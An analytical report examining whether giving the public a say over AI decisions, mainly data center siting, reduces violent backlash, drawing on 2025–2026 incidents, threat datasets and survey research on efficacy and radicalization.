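# Whether Public Participation in AI Decisions Reduces Violent Backlash

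## The claim that a say over AI prevents violence

Public participation in decisions about artificial intelligence (AI) gives people outside the responsible company or government office a formal part in those decisions. The disputed decisions are mostly about where developers put data centers (the large buildings full of servers that run AI models), which models companies release, and how employers automate work. Many arguments for participation have nothing to do with violence. For example, Daly (2026), in *AI needs public oversight, not just corporate control*, argues that people who depend on schools, employers and public agencies deserve a voice in where those bodies use AI.

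Since the spring of 2026, some researchers and commentators have argued that people who can vote, object or bargain over AI are less likely to attack the people and buildings behind it. Two attacks in a single week that April prompted the argument. Someone shot at the home of an Indianapolis councilman who had backed a data center, and a man allegedly threw a Molotov cocktail at the house of Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. Lawful opposition is far more common than such attacks. Seven in ten Americans oppose the construction of AI data centers in their area, according to a Gallup poll cited in the Soufan Center's *A Year of Monitoring* (2026). The center, a research organization that studies terrorism, found that explicit and credible threats made up only a fraction of the online opposition it tracked.

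### Harm, closed routes and missing culprits

The fullest theory behind the claim comes from Yannick Veilleux-Lepage, who studies political violence at the Royal Military College of Canada. In an April 2026 article, he asked whether the spread of AI creates the conditions from which political violence has grown in the past, whereas most research on AI and terrorism has focused on how attackers might use AI. In his account, the two most important conditions are that people believe a technology is causing them tangible harm and that they believe the legitimate routes to redress are closed to them. Neither belief has to be true. During the COVID-19 pandemic, attackers in the United Kingdom destroyed about 90 phone towers because of a false story that linked 5G to the virus.

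Veilleux-Lepage sorts grievances about AI into three domains. *Economic order* covers how gains and losses are distributed, including workers' loss of income and of the status their skills gave them, the concentration of profits in a few firms, and the power and water costs that towns bear for data centers. *State and institutional power* covers governments' failure to regulate AI, their use of it against people through surveillance or military targeting, and the fear that AI will cause a catastrophe before slow institutions can act. *Social and personal fabric* covers harms to private life, such as recommendation feeds that crowd out family and school, and direct injuries, such as the suicide of a 14-year-old after long exchanges with a companion chatbot.

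The domains share what Veilleux-Lepage calls the accountability gap, meaning serious harm for which the victim can find no person who decided on it. For example, an algorithm may deny a benefits claim when the people who designed it did so months earlier and knew nothing of the claimant. He expects the blame to shift to whoever or whatever is within reach, such as an executive, a substation, or the local politician who approved the rezoning. The Counter Extremism Project, a nonprofit that tracks extremist movements, writes in *Anti-Tech Extremism and the Data Center Challenge* that data centers give the system "a physical address". Veilleux-Lepage thinks a "tempo problem" makes matters worse, because AI spreads faster than regulators, courts and labor law adapt, so even the formal means of redress that exist come too late to help.

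He presents the framework as theoretical. He built it from historical analogies, neighboring social movements and a few early AI cases, mostly in North America and Western Europe, and he did not test it against a dataset or try to predict how often violence will occur. He also acknowledges that hundreds of millions of people share these worries, but fewer than a handful of alleged attackers have acted on them. He answers that grievance is necessary for violence but not sufficient, and that other processes of radicalization build on it in a small number of people.

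That reply defends the theory but makes it less useful in practice. A condition that holds for millions cannot explain why one person in Indianapolis fired a gun while the neighbors went to the planning meeting. Nor can a government use it to estimate how much violence would fall if the condition eased a little. If violence required a belief that all peaceful routes are closed, ending that belief in everyone would end the violence. But no procedure convinces everyone, and the few who stay unconvinced are the ones who could still become violent.

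Jordyn Abrams, a research fellow at George Washington University's Program on Extremism, turned the theory into advice two months later. *To Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence, Strengthen Democracy* (Abrams, 2026) reports that only 17 percent of Americans in 2025 trusted their government to do what is right always or most of the time, and that only 15 percent in a 2026 survey trusted AI companies to make the decisions about how AI develops. Many voters see technology executives and the federal government as one bloc. For some people who lose faith in the system, she writes, violence "can seem like the only answer", and executives' own talk of catastrophe adds urgency that a slow democratic process does little to relieve. She therefore wants policymakers to address legitimate complaints. Fourteen states were considering moratoriums (temporary legal halts) on data center construction, and she suggests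 that such measures "may release some of the pressure". She also wants police and intelligence agencies to look for signs of violent intent and leave peaceful opponents alone. Her figures show that distrust is common but do not connect it to violence, so she is right to say only that such measures "may" help.

Dave Karpf, who writes a newsletter on technology and politics, stated the claim more bluntly in April 2026. In *AI populism is a term that obscures more than it reveals*, he tells the AI industry that it can have legitimate or illegitimate backlash, but that an industry of its size will not avoid backlash altogether. He argues that the public turns to violence when orderly ways to object are missing or broken, as when the Luddites, English textile workers of the 1810s, smashed machines because the law forbade them to form unions.

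These writers agree more about the danger than about the remedy. The Counter Extremism Project asks for transparent approval of data centers, meaningful consultation with affected communities and accessible routes of appeal, all of which would clearly give the public a say. Abrams favors moratoriums, which a legislature could pass without consulting anyone. Veilleux-Lepage mostly proposes ways to make someone answer for harm, such as human oversight of important AI decisions, audits with legal force and clear lines of responsibility. The technology writer Jasmine Sun doubts that procedure is the point. In *AI populism's warning shots*, Sun (2026) sees only one peaceful way out, a "grand bargain" that addresses the public's main fears about AI and redistributes the gains, though she admits she does not know what it would look like. Her view offers another explanation for any apparent success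 of public participation. If a town votes down a data center and the threats stop, they may have stopped because residents got a vote or only because the data center was not built.

### What counts as a say

A *participatory channel* is a recognized procedure through which people outside the deciding body can influence a decision before it is final. A *binding* channel, such as a referendum or a union's bargaining right with a veto, settles the matter. Most channels are *advisory*, meaning that the decider may ignore the result. These include hearings, comment periods, and most citizens' assemblies, in which residents deliberate over a policy question.

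Channels also differ in timing. In Augusta Township, Michigan, the board approved a rezoning for a billion-dollar data center, and residents then got the question onto the August 4, 2026 ballot, as Planet Detroit (2026) reported. Because the vote came before the rezoning was final, it counts as a channel, and a binding one. Many other late channels are weaker. Michigan's zoning system generally brings residents in only after a developer has designed a project and applied, as Bridge Michigan reported, and by then they may have little chance to change it. Finally, channels differ in who can take part. A referendum is open to every voter, while an assembly of a hundred people leaves the rest of the town to trust its work.

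### What counts as backlash

*Backlash* is organized or individual opposition to a decision already made or under way, ranging from votes and lawsuits to attacks. *Protest* is collective public action meant to pressure a decision-maker without physical harm. *Political violence* is physical harm to people or property, or a credible threat of it, for a political reason. The Carnegie Endowment's *Political Violence in the U.S.* (2026), by Rachel Kleinfeld and Dalya Berkowitz, uses a broader definition. It includes intimidation that targets elected officials or aims to push a group out of public life, whether or not it involves a credible threat, so a count using that definition will be higher. *Destabilizing backlash* is backlash that uses violence or threats, or that stops public institutions such as councils, courts and election offices from doing their work.

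Most of the hard cases for this claim come from Saline Township, a Michigan farming community of about 2,200 people. In September 2025 its board voted 4–1 against rezoning 575 acres of farmland for a data center that OpenAI and Oracle would use. The developer and the landowners sued two days later, and the board soon agreed to a settlement that let the project go ahead, as Inside Climate News reported in *Data Center Developer Takes a Small Michigan Farming Community to Court*.

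A lawsuit is a form of backlash, whoever brings it. If residents had sued and a judge had stopped the project, the company might have lost billions, but nothing destabilizing would have happened, because the court would have been doing its job. The same is true of the developer's suit against the board's refusal. That suit overturned a decision most residents wanted, which is a serious objection to the outcome, but it doesn't show that the suit was destabilizing.

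A recall election, in which voters remove an official before the term ends, is also lawful backlash. It replaces board members while the board keeps working. Saline's residents tried one over the settlement and failed. In Festus, Missouri, voters ousted four council members at the polls a week after the council approved a $6 billion data center, according to Raw Story's *Industry giants panicking as opposition to AI intensifies with unprecedented speed*. A recall doesn't give voters a say over the data center, because the approval stands whoever wins. It does influence the next council, whose members know that voters may remove them too.

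Hostile hearings are harder to classify. The Sun Times News (2025) reported that at a Saline meeting in November 2025, a woman's voice rose to a scream as she asked the board how it dared, and other comments came close to personal attacks. The treasurer wept. The board still heard its residents and answered them, so the meeting counts as protest under these definitions. A crowd that shouts until the board cannot hear a case or take a vote has gone beyond protest, even if nobody throws a punch. It takes judgment to decide when disruption has gone from one lost evening to an institution that cannot work, and researchers who count such events should say how they decided.

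Anonymous threats can be destabilizing even when they aren't credible. The Soufan Center found hundreds of posts with threatening language in a year of discussion about data centers, ranging from harassment to direct threats of violence. Many named no particular person or place, and a guillotine GIF under a construction announcement is not a credible threat. In May 2026 Saline's treasurer, Jennifer Zink, resigned at a public meeting and gave the threats as her reason, as 404 Media reported in *Township Leader Resigns in Tears Over OpenAI Data Center Death Threats*. The township lost an officer, whether or not the senders meant what they wrote. In survey results collected by the Carnegie Endowment, between 37 and 47 percent of local public servants said in 2025 that threats and harassment had made them less willing to do things such as work on controversial topics, run again or appear in public.

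According to *Can AI tolerate a disruptive democracy?* (Holdo, 2026), Wynd Kaufmyn, a retired teacher, was the first person jailed for protesting against AI. She had helped the group StopAI block the entrance to OpenAI's offices and refused to leave when police arrived. The district attorney spoke of protesters who endanger public safety. Her action was illegal and meant to disrupt, but it counts here as protest because it harmed nobody and targeted a private company, which this report does not treat as an institution. Someone who counts private firms as institutions would classify it as destabilizing backlash, and would find more such backlash in 2026.

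### Less violence and less backlash are different goals

A formal channel for public participation could lower violence and raise opposition at the same time. A referendum gives opponents a date to organize around, a petition to circulate and a reason to recruit people who had not thought about the issue. Some people who might have made threats may campaign instead, but so may many who would otherwise not have taken part.

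Raw Story reported that local opposition blocked or delayed at least 48 projects worth $156 billion in 2025. If there are few attacks alongside that opposition, a police chief has reason to be content, but a developer does not. Karpf expects companies to treat public participation as damage and look for ways around it. He thinks this is a mistake because the friction keeps opposition lawful. His advice makes sense only to someone who will accept more lawful resistance in exchange for less violence. It gives companies no reason to expect quiet approvals in return for giving the public a say.

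### The premises

Stripped of its rhetoric, the claim rests on four premises.

1. Closed channels contribute to violence.
2. Opening a channel lowers violence.
3. The people likely to turn violent are people whom the channel reaches.
4. Governments and companies can make channels over AI decisions real enough to work.

Abrams, Karpf and Veilleux-Lepage argue mainly that a lack of channels for participation contributes to violence, and they treat the claim that opening such channels reduces it as a consequence. The second claim does not necessarily follow from the first, because giving people a say late may not undo the anger that built up while they had none, and a hearing that changes nothing may add to it.

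The early AI cases look worst for the claim on whether participation reaches the people who might turn violent. Sun noted that the man accused of attacking Altman's house had joined a Discord server (an online chat group) of Pause AI, a lawful campaign. In Indianapolis, many residents had voiced opposition to the data center, though it is unclear whether the gunman was among them. The Soufan Center (2026) wrote in May that some of the most threatening language online arises around local decisions on data centers. Those decisions already involve hearings and votes, which could mean that hearings provoke threats, or only that people make threats over what happens near their homes. Kleinfeld and Berkowitz add that politically engaged young Americans are among the most accepting of political violence, in part because they think the system is too broken to change by ordinary means. Such people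 already know how to take part but doubt that it works.

Karpf himself insists that the Altman suspect and the people at zoning meetings have practically nothing in common, since the suspect worried about human extinction and the others worry about power bills and pollution. If he is right, a better zoning process will calm the zoning opponents, who were mostly peaceful to begin with, but do little about the suspect's concern. Veilleux-Lepage's own account of the extinction fear also suggests that consultation would do little for the people who hold it most fiercely, because they think time is running out and a consultation takes time.

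Saline Township again complicates the premise about real channels. The residents had a hearing and a board that agreed with them, and they lost anyway. They could not call a referendum either. The township's attorney explained that voters could have challenged an approval by the board, but the board had refused the rezoning and the approval came through a court settlement, which is not subject to referendum (The Sun Times News, 2026). The board then received threats, although its attorney said that none of its members had wanted the data center. Veilleux-Lepage's accountability gap would lead one to expect much the same, since the developer was far away and the treasurer was in the room. One township proves little about the general rule, but it shows that a channel can exist, produce the answer people asked for, and still leave them, in the words of one resident at the meeting, "stuck with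 it".

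## Opposition, threats and attacks over AI in 2025 and 2026

Nearly all the opposition to AI that researchers have counted concerns data centers. A data center has an address, a permit application and usually a public hearing, so its opponents are easy to find. People who fear future models or have lost work to current ones are harder to find and are missing from the main tallies.

### Lawful opposition

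Many of the figures come from Data Center Watch, which Gizmodo's *75 Data Center Projects Were Disrupted in the First Quarter of 2026* identifies as a project of 10a Labs. The firm does AI research and red-teaming, which means attacking AI systems to find their weaknesses. Rogelberg's *Data center hate is snowballing* (2026) reports that Data Center Watch counted at least 75 delayed or cancelled projects, worth more than $130 billion, in the first three months of 2026. Over the same months, the project's count of active opposition groups rose from 396 to 833, in 49 states.

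Rogelberg's headline presents the quarter as worse for developers than the whole of 2025, which is true by number of projects but not by value. Raw Story's figure for 2025 was 48 projects, and those were worth $156 billion, more than the quarter's total. If both totals rest on the same method, the average project on the list shrank from about $3.3 billion to about $1.7 billion. Either opponents had begun to fight smaller projects or the researchers had begun to notice them. The number of groups can likewise rise because more people organize or because researchers look harder.

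It is also hard to tell how many of these projects opponents stopped. In Wake County, North Carolina, the developer Natelli Investments withdrew its applications for a 190-acre data center after residents protested, petitioned and spoke at public meetings, but the company blamed changes to the zoning ordinance. Data Center Watch names other obstacles, including regulation, utility supply and an aging power grid. Kevin O'Leary, an investor who backs a $100 billion data center in Utah, claims that Chinese money funds the national groups. Rogelberg found little evidence for this, and experts describe the opposition as homegrown.

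In some places, opponents organized in response to rumors of a data center, before any developer had filed an application. A hearing held after the filing will include people who made up their minds months earlier. Miquel Vila, the project's lead researcher, said that rural residents have little experience with large data centers, which makes their meetings more heated and harder for politicians and developers to manage.

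ACLED, which collects data on protest and political violence worldwide, counts events instead of groups. Its *United States and Canada Overview* (2026) reports close to 75 demonstrations against data center construction in the first four months of 2026. The match with the 75 disrupted projects is a coincidence. More than 40 percent of the demonstrations took place in April, when there were about as many of them as demonstrations against President Trump. Even if a different group had organized each one, more than nine in ten of the groups on Data Center Watch's list would have held none in those months. The groups put much of their work into petitions and public meetings, and Vila expects them to put more into hiring lawyers.

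A June 2026 poll by Heatmap Pro, the research arm of the climate news outlet Heatmap, found that seven in ten respondents opposed data centers near their homes, the same share that Gallup found. Opposition was strongest among Democrats and young people, but data centers had become less popular among Americans in general. In South Carolina, South Dakota and Michigan, opposition is bipartisan or mainly Republican, and Republican critics complain of secrecy, falling property values, higher utility rates and changes to the area's identity. *The data center backlash is reshaping American politics* (Neuman, 2026) likewise describes a dispute that cuts across the parties and has produced unexpected alliances. According to Pew figures cited by ACLED, 42 percent of Americans live within five miles of an operating or planned data center.

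These polls measure opinion about having a data center nearby, and someone can oppose one and still use ChatGPT every day. The survey Abrams cites on trust in AI companies is a better guide to attitudes toward the industry. The polls also don't show who might turn violent. Heatmap Pro found young people among the most opposed to data centers, but these may not be the same young people whom Kleinfeld and Berkowitz found to be accepting of political violence.

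### Threats

The Soufan Center collected posts about data centers from July 2025 to July 2026, mainly on X and Reddit, both with automated tools and by hand. The volume of discussion was high throughout, surged in April 2026, the month of the two attacks, and then settled at a higher level than before. Threats, however, came in bursts that soon died down. This seems to conflict with Tom's Hardware's *Officials nationwide face death threats and gunfire over AI data center projects*, which reported in August that threats had stayed elevated since April. Both could be true if threats rose after July, or if the two sources relied on different monitoring.

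Most of the direct threats were to sabotage infrastructure. Threats against council members, planning commissions and companies made up a small minority of the hundreds of threatening posts. The center gives no total for the posts it collected, so readers can't convert its "fraction" into a percentage. It probably missed some threats, since many users wrote in memes, emojis and deliberate misspellings to get past content moderation, which a keyword search also misses. It drew mainly on X and Reddit, so it will also have seen little of Facebook.

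Heatmap's *How Worried Should Data Center Developers Be About Violence?* reports that news of the Indianapolis shooting spread widely in a Facebook group called "Say NO to Data Centers", where most comments endorsed the shooting and the top one drew almost 640 likes. The Soufan Center also found supportive messages after the attack on Altman's house, though far fewer than after the killing of UnitedHealthcare's chief executive in December 2024. Such approval, though not itself a threat, may persuade someone considering an attack that others would applaud it. Clara Broekaert, a research analyst at the center, told Heatmap that she had also heard violent language in public hearings. She expected more sabotage but no great rise in violence against people.

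The Soufan Center's *Violent Threats and Data Center Resistance Accelerate* (2026) described these users' frustration with the indifference of companies and governments, and their anger at decisions they thought undemocratic. Both are complaints about not being heard. By July, though, the center thought that polluted water and the forced sale of homes had the greatest potential to radicalize people, while most proposed laws dealt with the power grid and electricity bills. A public hearing would help people with polluted water only if it led to clean water.

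The best source on threats against officials is the Bridging Divides Initiative, a research group at Princeton University that tracks political violence in the United States. It has surveyed more than 6,500 local elected officials over 13 rounds and reports that hostility toward them has stayed high since 2022, well before most of the data center disputes. Its *Threats and Harassment Dataset* (2026) contains 550 incidents for 2025. None of the published categories isolates data centers. The nearest is "community-specific grievances", which had no recorded cases in December 2025. In March 2026, the month before the Indianapolis shooting, the dataset gained 15 incidents, most of them with unknown or unclassified motives.

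The Soufan Center knows what a threat was about but seldom whether it frightened anyone. Princeton's researchers often don't know why an official was targeted. Neither group can show how much data centers added to the threats officials already faced. Those threats often increase in election years, according to Princeton's School of Public and International Affairs (Princeton SPIA, 2026), and 2026 was a midterm year.

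There is even less evidence about companies. Hindustan Times' *The AI Backlash Has Tech Executives Fearing for Their Lives* (2026) reported that violent threats against AI companies were rising and had led to security incidents. Police in Philadelphia have been watching critics of data centers online. A bulletin that The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) could not verify stated with "medium confidence" that data centers in the region might face threats, but it cited no specific plan.

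### Attacks and prosecutions

Before April 2026, physical attacks on AI in the United States were mostly sporadic sabotage of self-driving taxis, though there had also been threats over data centers. In February, police arrested a man in Troy, Illinois, for threatening to shoot employees of a developer that was working in his community. In March, a California company sued activists, alleging that they had suggested assassinating people involved in its project. Heatmap counts both as warnings of violence, but the evidence for the second is the company's own claim.

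On the morning of April 6, Ron Gibson, a member of the Indianapolis City-County Council, found that someone had fired 13 shots into his home and left a note that read "No Data Centers". His child was in the house, but nobody was injured. Gibson had spoken in favor of a data center in his district less than a week earlier, according to The Indiana Lawyer's *Indy police, FBI investigating shots fired at City-County Council member's home*. Accounts differ on whether he also voted for it. Good Morning America reported that the city's Metropolitan Development Commission approved the project on April 1.

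Police called the shooting isolated and targeted, and the FBI joined the investigation. Police had no suspect when CBS News covered the case that week, ACLED still described the gunman as unidentified in its May overview, and no report of an arrest has surfaced since. Axios' *City-County Councilor Ron Gibson stands by data center after shooting* (2026) reported that opposition to data centers had been widespread and staunch across the county, but that this was the first time it had turned violent. Gibson kept supporting the data center after the shooting.

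Prosecutors allege that four days later Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, threw a firebomb at Sam Altman's house in San Francisco and, less than an hour afterward, threatened to burn down OpenAI's headquarters. The fire burned an exterior gate and hurt nobody. An FBI official called the attack "planned, targeted and extremely serious", according to OPB's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026).

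Moreno-Gama pleaded not guilty on May 5 to state charges of attempted murder and attempted arson, the Associated Press (2026) reported. He also faces federal charges. His public defender, Diamond Ward, accuses the authorities of "turning a vandalism case into an attempted murder" case, according to Bloomberg Government's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says*. She says he was in acute psychosis at the time and is now receiving treatment. His diagnosis would let the defense ask for diversion, which replaces prosecution with treatment, but as of July 8 the defense was not seeking it. By then the judge had scheduled the preliminary hearing for August 19, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026).

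After the attempted firebombing, some Silicon Valley figures accused the industry's critics of inspiring political violence, The Philadelphia Inquirer reported in *Attempted firebombing has tech titans worried about AI backlash* (2026). After the Indianapolis shooting, the co-chairs of the AI Infrastructure Coalition, a trade group, said that opponents' "heated and false language" has consequences. Organized opponents condemned the violence. Protect Martindale Brightwood, the neighborhood group formed to fight the Indianapolis project, said it would not let violence define the movement, Mirror Indy (2026) reported. The group that Moreno-Gama had joined distanced itself from him.

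The later cases are less clear. In June, the authorities disrupted a plot to kill senior government officials at UFC Freedom 250, a mixed martial arts event at the White House. The Soufan Center lists data centers' water use among a range of grievances behind the plot. In July, Extinction Rebellion activists in the Netherlands threw balloons filled with chemicals at a Microsoft data center, citing electricity use and the undemocratic power of the very rich. The Soufan Center treats this as an escalation but does not mention whether it damaged anything, which would determine whether it was protest or political violence.

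### Threats against officials on both sides

Saline's board received threats after it had voted the way its residents wanted and then settled a lawsuit. A clearer case came up in Marshall, Michigan, in August 2026. On August 3 the city council passed a one-year moratorium on new data centers, a measure of the kind Abrams thought might relieve some of the pressure. On August 12 the police told the mayor of a credible death threat against council members, connected to the data center project. The police have not named a suspect, and Tom's Hardware notes that nobody knows whether the sender supports or opposes data centers.

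The meaning of the case depends on the missing detail of whether the sender wanted the data center. If so, the moratorium shifted the grievance from the project's opponents to its supporters. If the sender opposed it, a year's halt was too little, or came too late to matter to someone already that angry. Both possibilities count against the idea that a popular decision calms everyone, but they call for different remedies.

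People threatened the government of Salix, Iowa, a town of 300, in May, after it had annexed 900 acres for a site Google was considering, and again in August, as the council prepared to vote on a moratorium. Mayor Kevin Nelson said posts on Facebook called for "various death and terroristic type things" against the whole town government. The council postponed its meeting for a week, then rejected the moratorium by three votes to two, with police officers in the room. The posts count as destabilizing backlash because they delayed an elected body's work.

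Elsewhere, threats went to officials who had approved projects. A commissioner in Box Elder County, Utah, who had voted for a data center told a television station that police were stationed outside his house. According to Tom's Hardware, NBC News reported on August 21 that city leaders across the country were getting death threats over data centers whichever way they voted. In September, Gliha and Freeman (2026) reported in *Community debates over data centers boiling over into arrests, reported threats* that police were arresting residents at public meetings.

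Threats from both sides would be a problem for the claim that public participation reduces violent backlash, because a vote or hearing always leaves somebody on the losing side. But officials can be threatened whichever way they vote without the threats being equally common. If officials who approve data centers receive nine threats for every one that goes to officials who refuse, refusing still removes most of the danger. Checking this would require sorting the threats by how the official voted and comparing them with the number of votes each way. Data Center Watch's list of projects and Princeton's list of threats might make that possible, if Princeton's list recorded which threats concerned data centers.

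News outlets are also more likely to cover public participation when it fails. A death threat in a town of 300 makes national news, while a town where residents debate and vote without threats does not. The cases above can therefore show that participation does not always prevent threats, but not how often it does.

### Motives, and whether anyone had tried to be heard

The two April attacks had very different apparent motives. The Indianapolis note was about data centers, and Gibson had just supported one that a city commission could have refused. Nobody knows whether the gunman lived nearby or had ever spoken at a meeting. Residents had been able to object, and the shooting came five days after the commission approved the project, so the approval is a likelier trigger than a lack of hearings. This is compatible with the claim that public participation reduces violent backlash if the gunman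 thought the hearings were a sham, but it counts against the claim if the gunman believed the process was fair and could not accept losing.

According to the federal complaint, Moreno-Gama's writings concern AI's risk to humanity and "our impending extinction". No formal procedure lets the public influence which models OpenAI builds, so by a strict definition he had no way to participate in those decisions. But he did have a lawful outlet in Pause AI, where he posted regularly. The Soufan Center found that his online record suggests he went from an interest in AI safety, to fear of AI as a threat to human existence, to praise for martyrdom.

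A campaign does not give its members a part in the decisions, so this case doesn't show whether having one would have stopped him. It does suggest that being among law-abiding campaigners and having a chance to argue are not enough to keep everyone from violence. If the defense is right about psychosis, his political beliefs may explain less of his behavior than his writings suggest, and a better way to participate might have made no difference.

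The other incidents leave even more open.

| Incident (2026) | Complaint | Was a channel open? | Had the person used it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shooting at Gibson's home, April | A local data center | Yes, before a city commission | Unknown, no suspect |
| Firebomb at Altman's home, April | Human extinction | No formal one over OpenAI's models | No, but he had joined a lawful campaign |
| Threats in Saline Township, spring | A local data center | Yes, until a court settlement overrode the board's refusal | Unknown |
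| White House plot, June | Many, including data centers' water use | Unclear | Unknown |
| Balloons at a Dutch data center, July | Power of the very rich, electricity use | Unclear | Unknown |
| Threat in Marshall, August | Unknown | Yes, and the council had passed a moratorium | Unknown |
| Posts in Salix, August | Apparently a local annexation and moratorium | Yes, a council vote was pending | Unknown |

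In disputes over a particular local project, residents generally had a hearing, a council vote or both. Violence and threats over AI have come mainly from places where people could object but had lost, feared losing, or had won only temporarily. But hearings are routine in American zoning, so most of these sites would probably have had one whether or not hearings affect the risk of violence.

The White House plot also makes motives harder to interpret, because a person with many grievances may lose one when a town refuses a data center and keep the rest. The Miami Herald reported that the threats in Saline included a wish that board members die of Lyme disease. That wish expresses hatred, but we cannot tell from it whether a referendum, a smaller project or a sincere apology would have softened that hatred.

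The last column matters most for the claim, which assumes that a channel for public participation would reach the people likely to turn violent. Trials may fill some of its gaps, since they often reveal what a defendant did in the months before an attack, but the shooting in Indianapolis, the clearest case of violence over a local AI decision, has no defendant.

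## How a say in decisions could lower violence or raise it

Nobody knows whether the Indianapolis gunman had objected to the data center lawfully, so for now the case for participation depends on how having a say might change what such a person does. It could give him a better chance of success than violence, remove his complaint, persuade him that the decision was fair, or turn his allies against him. It could also bring angry people together, raise hopes and then disappoint them, show everyone which officials to blame, or provoke the people who lose influence because of it. Several of these effects may operate in one town at once, and researchers can't tell them apart by counting threats alone. The effects differ in whose behavior changes, when it changes, and what happens to peaceful opposition in the meantime.

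### Substitution

*Substitution* means that people turn from violence to a legal channel because the channel now offers better odds. Suppose a man values stopping a project at 100, in whatever units he uses to weigh his choices. He believes that the legal route of petitions, hearings and lawsuits has a 2 percent chance of stopping it, and he puts the time and money it would take at 3. The legal route is therefore worth 2 − 3 = −1 to him. He believes that violence has a 5 percent chance of success, and he puts its drawbacks, mostly the risk of prison, at 4, so it is worth 5 − 4 = +1. Doing nothing is worth 0, so he chooses violence.

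Now suppose the town gives residents a binding vote, and he thinks he has a 20 percent chance of winning it. The legal route is then worth 20 − 3 = +17, so he campaigns instead. He would have switched at any chance above 4 percent, because the legal route only has to be worth more to him than violence. An advisory hearing would not change his choice if he thought it gave him only a 2 percent chance.

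| Invented case | Value of the legal route | Value of violence | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal odds of 2% | −1 | +1 | Violence |
| Advisory hearing added, odds still 2% | −1 | +1 | Violence |
| Binding vote, odds of 20% | +17 | +1 | Legal route |
| Moral cost of violence is 60, legal odds of 2% | −1 | −59 | Stays home |
| Moral cost of violence is 60, legal odds of 20% | +17 | −59 | Legal route |
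| Expects catastrophe before the vote can take effect | −3 | +1 | Violence |

Most people are like the person with a moral cost of 60. They would have to believe that violence had a better than 64 percent chance of success before considering it, so in practice they never do. A better channel can't make them less violent, but it can lead them to object, because they will do so when objecting has a 20 percent chance of success but not when it has a 2 percent chance. A town made up mostly of such people might see one fewer attack and much more opposition.

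The legal channel also fails to influence someone who expects catastrophe before it can deliver, because he sees its odds of success as zero whatever the rules are. If he fears human extinction, he will value stopping the project at far more than 100. At a value of 10,000, a 5 percent chance of stopping it through violence is worth 500, which outweighs a moral reluctance of 60. Daniel Moreno-Gama, the man accused of attacking Sam Altman's house, may have held such a belief.

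So far the man has had to choose between campaigning and violence. If he can do both, and their chances of success are independent, adding violence with 5 percent odds to a campaign with 20 percent odds raises his total odds to 24 percent. That gain is worth 4 to him, the same amount he expects to lose by attacking, so he is indifferent. If he thought violence had 6 percent odds, he would do both. The campaign is therefore a weaker substitute for violence than the table suggests, unless he also thinks an attack would discredit the campaign. In that case, even a small loss of votes would tip him against attacking.

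These are the odds as people perceive them, and people are often mistaken. Ron Gibson went on supporting the Indianapolis data center after someone shot at his house, so the real odds of stopping a project that way may be close to zero. People may also underestimate their chances of stopping a project legally, since developers delayed or cancelled many projects in early 2026, though not all because of opponents. Telling residents about such cases might lead a few people to choose legal means over violence, without any new procedure. Giving way to threats would have the opposite effect. The council in Salix, Iowa, may have had good reasons to postpone its meeting after the threats on Facebook, but someone watching could conclude that threats work.

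Substitution should affect both sides of a dispute. Lacroix (2022), in *Ballots instead of Bullets?*, describes a "discouragement effect" when voting shuts out one group. That group stops putting effort into elections because it is sure to lose them, and its opponents stop because they are sure to win. Both then have more reason to compete in other ways, including by force. When the vote becomes fair, both have a reason to go back to it. Lacroix also argues that intimidation works best when there are few people to intimidate. This suggests referendums have a further advantage over council votes, since a person can threaten five council members but would struggle to threaten a thousand anonymous voters. He was writing about the American South, however, and nobody has tested the idea on data centers.

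### Whether people who feel powerless favor violence

If substitution is right, people who doubt that lawful action works should be more open to violence. Psychologists call the belief that one's group can change its situation *efficacy*. In *Explaining Radical Group Behaviour* (2011), Tausch, Becker and colleagues examined efficacy in three surveys.

Researchers surveyed 332 students in the German state of Hessen in January 2008, after the state had introduced tuition fees and while a lawsuit against them was under way. For each extra point on a seven-point scale of belief that students could win, willingness to take lawful action such as demonstrating rose by about a third of a point. Willingness to throw stones, set fires or attack people fell by 0.02 points, a statistically significant but tiny drop. Nearly everyone had ruled violence out, which left little variation for any belief to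 explain. Students who held this belief more strongly were, if anything, slightly more willing to block buildings and highways.

The researchers asked 156 Muslim students at a university in Aligarh, India, about their support for violence by Muslim groups. Those who thought Muslims could improve their situation supported it a little less, but the link was not significant. The third survey recruited 466 British Muslims through Facebook and measured political efficacy by asking whether votes decide how the country is run, whether respondents felt represented, and whether they could rely on the government to do the right thing. People with low scores were more supportive of violence against Western military forces in Muslim countries, but no more supportive of violence against civilians.

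The expected link appeared clearly in one survey, for one kind of target in another, and not at all in the third. Tausch and colleagues suspected that a sense of powerlessness matters more when the target is the government or others people blame. If they are right, powerlessness could matter for threats against a council member who approved a data center. But the surveys measured attitudes at one moment, so admiring violence may have led people to dismiss voting, rather than the reverse. The British measure also mixes a belief about odds with a feeling of being fairly treated, so it can't show which of the two matters.

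Contempt was a more consistent predictor than powerlessness. In all three surveys, people who felt contempt, for example toward those who advocated tuition fees, were more willing to commit violence or more supportive of it. Anger mostly led to petitions and demonstrations, although in Britain it also went with support for violence against military targets. Earlier research cited by Tausch and colleagues suggests that contempt often develops when repeated anger goes unresolved. A channel that settles complaints early might therefore prevent contempt, a benefit the worked example leaves out.

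A newer set of surveys casts more doubt on substitution. Uysal, Drury and Acar (2025), in *‘Nothing to lose or a world to win’*, surveyed 3,833 people in Germany, Turkey and the United Kingdom, most of them in a representative German sample. The Turkish survey concerned the Kurdish resistance and the British one the campaign for Scottish independence. Uysal and colleagues asked whether particular tactics work, whereas earlier researchers had usually asked whether a group could succeed. They studied "confrontational" action, a broader category than violence that includes clashes with police and protests that risk arrest.

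People were more willing to take confrontational action if they thought that it worked and that protest violence was legitimate. Doubting peaceful tactics did not make them more willing, and neither did low political trust by itself, though people with low trust were more likely to see protest violence as legitimate. In the terms of the example, the 5 percent and the moral cost mattered, and the 2 percent hardly did. This weakens the case for reducing violence by improving the legal route, since a better channel raises only the 2 percent. But the surveys can't show whether a better channel would reduce violence, because they compared people with different beliefs and did not follow anyone before and after a channel opened.

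Lucarini, Cocco and colleagues (2025), in *From who we are to what we are willing to do*, surveyed 587 people in Chile and 438 in Italy. They used expectancy-value theory, which holds that people are more likely to do something if they expect it to bring a result they want. In Chile, people who identified with an activist cause had more faith in lawful action, and people with more of that faith were less willing to break the rules. The Italian survey did not show this. In both countries, people who identified with the cause also tended to think that rule-breaking works, which made them more willing to do it.

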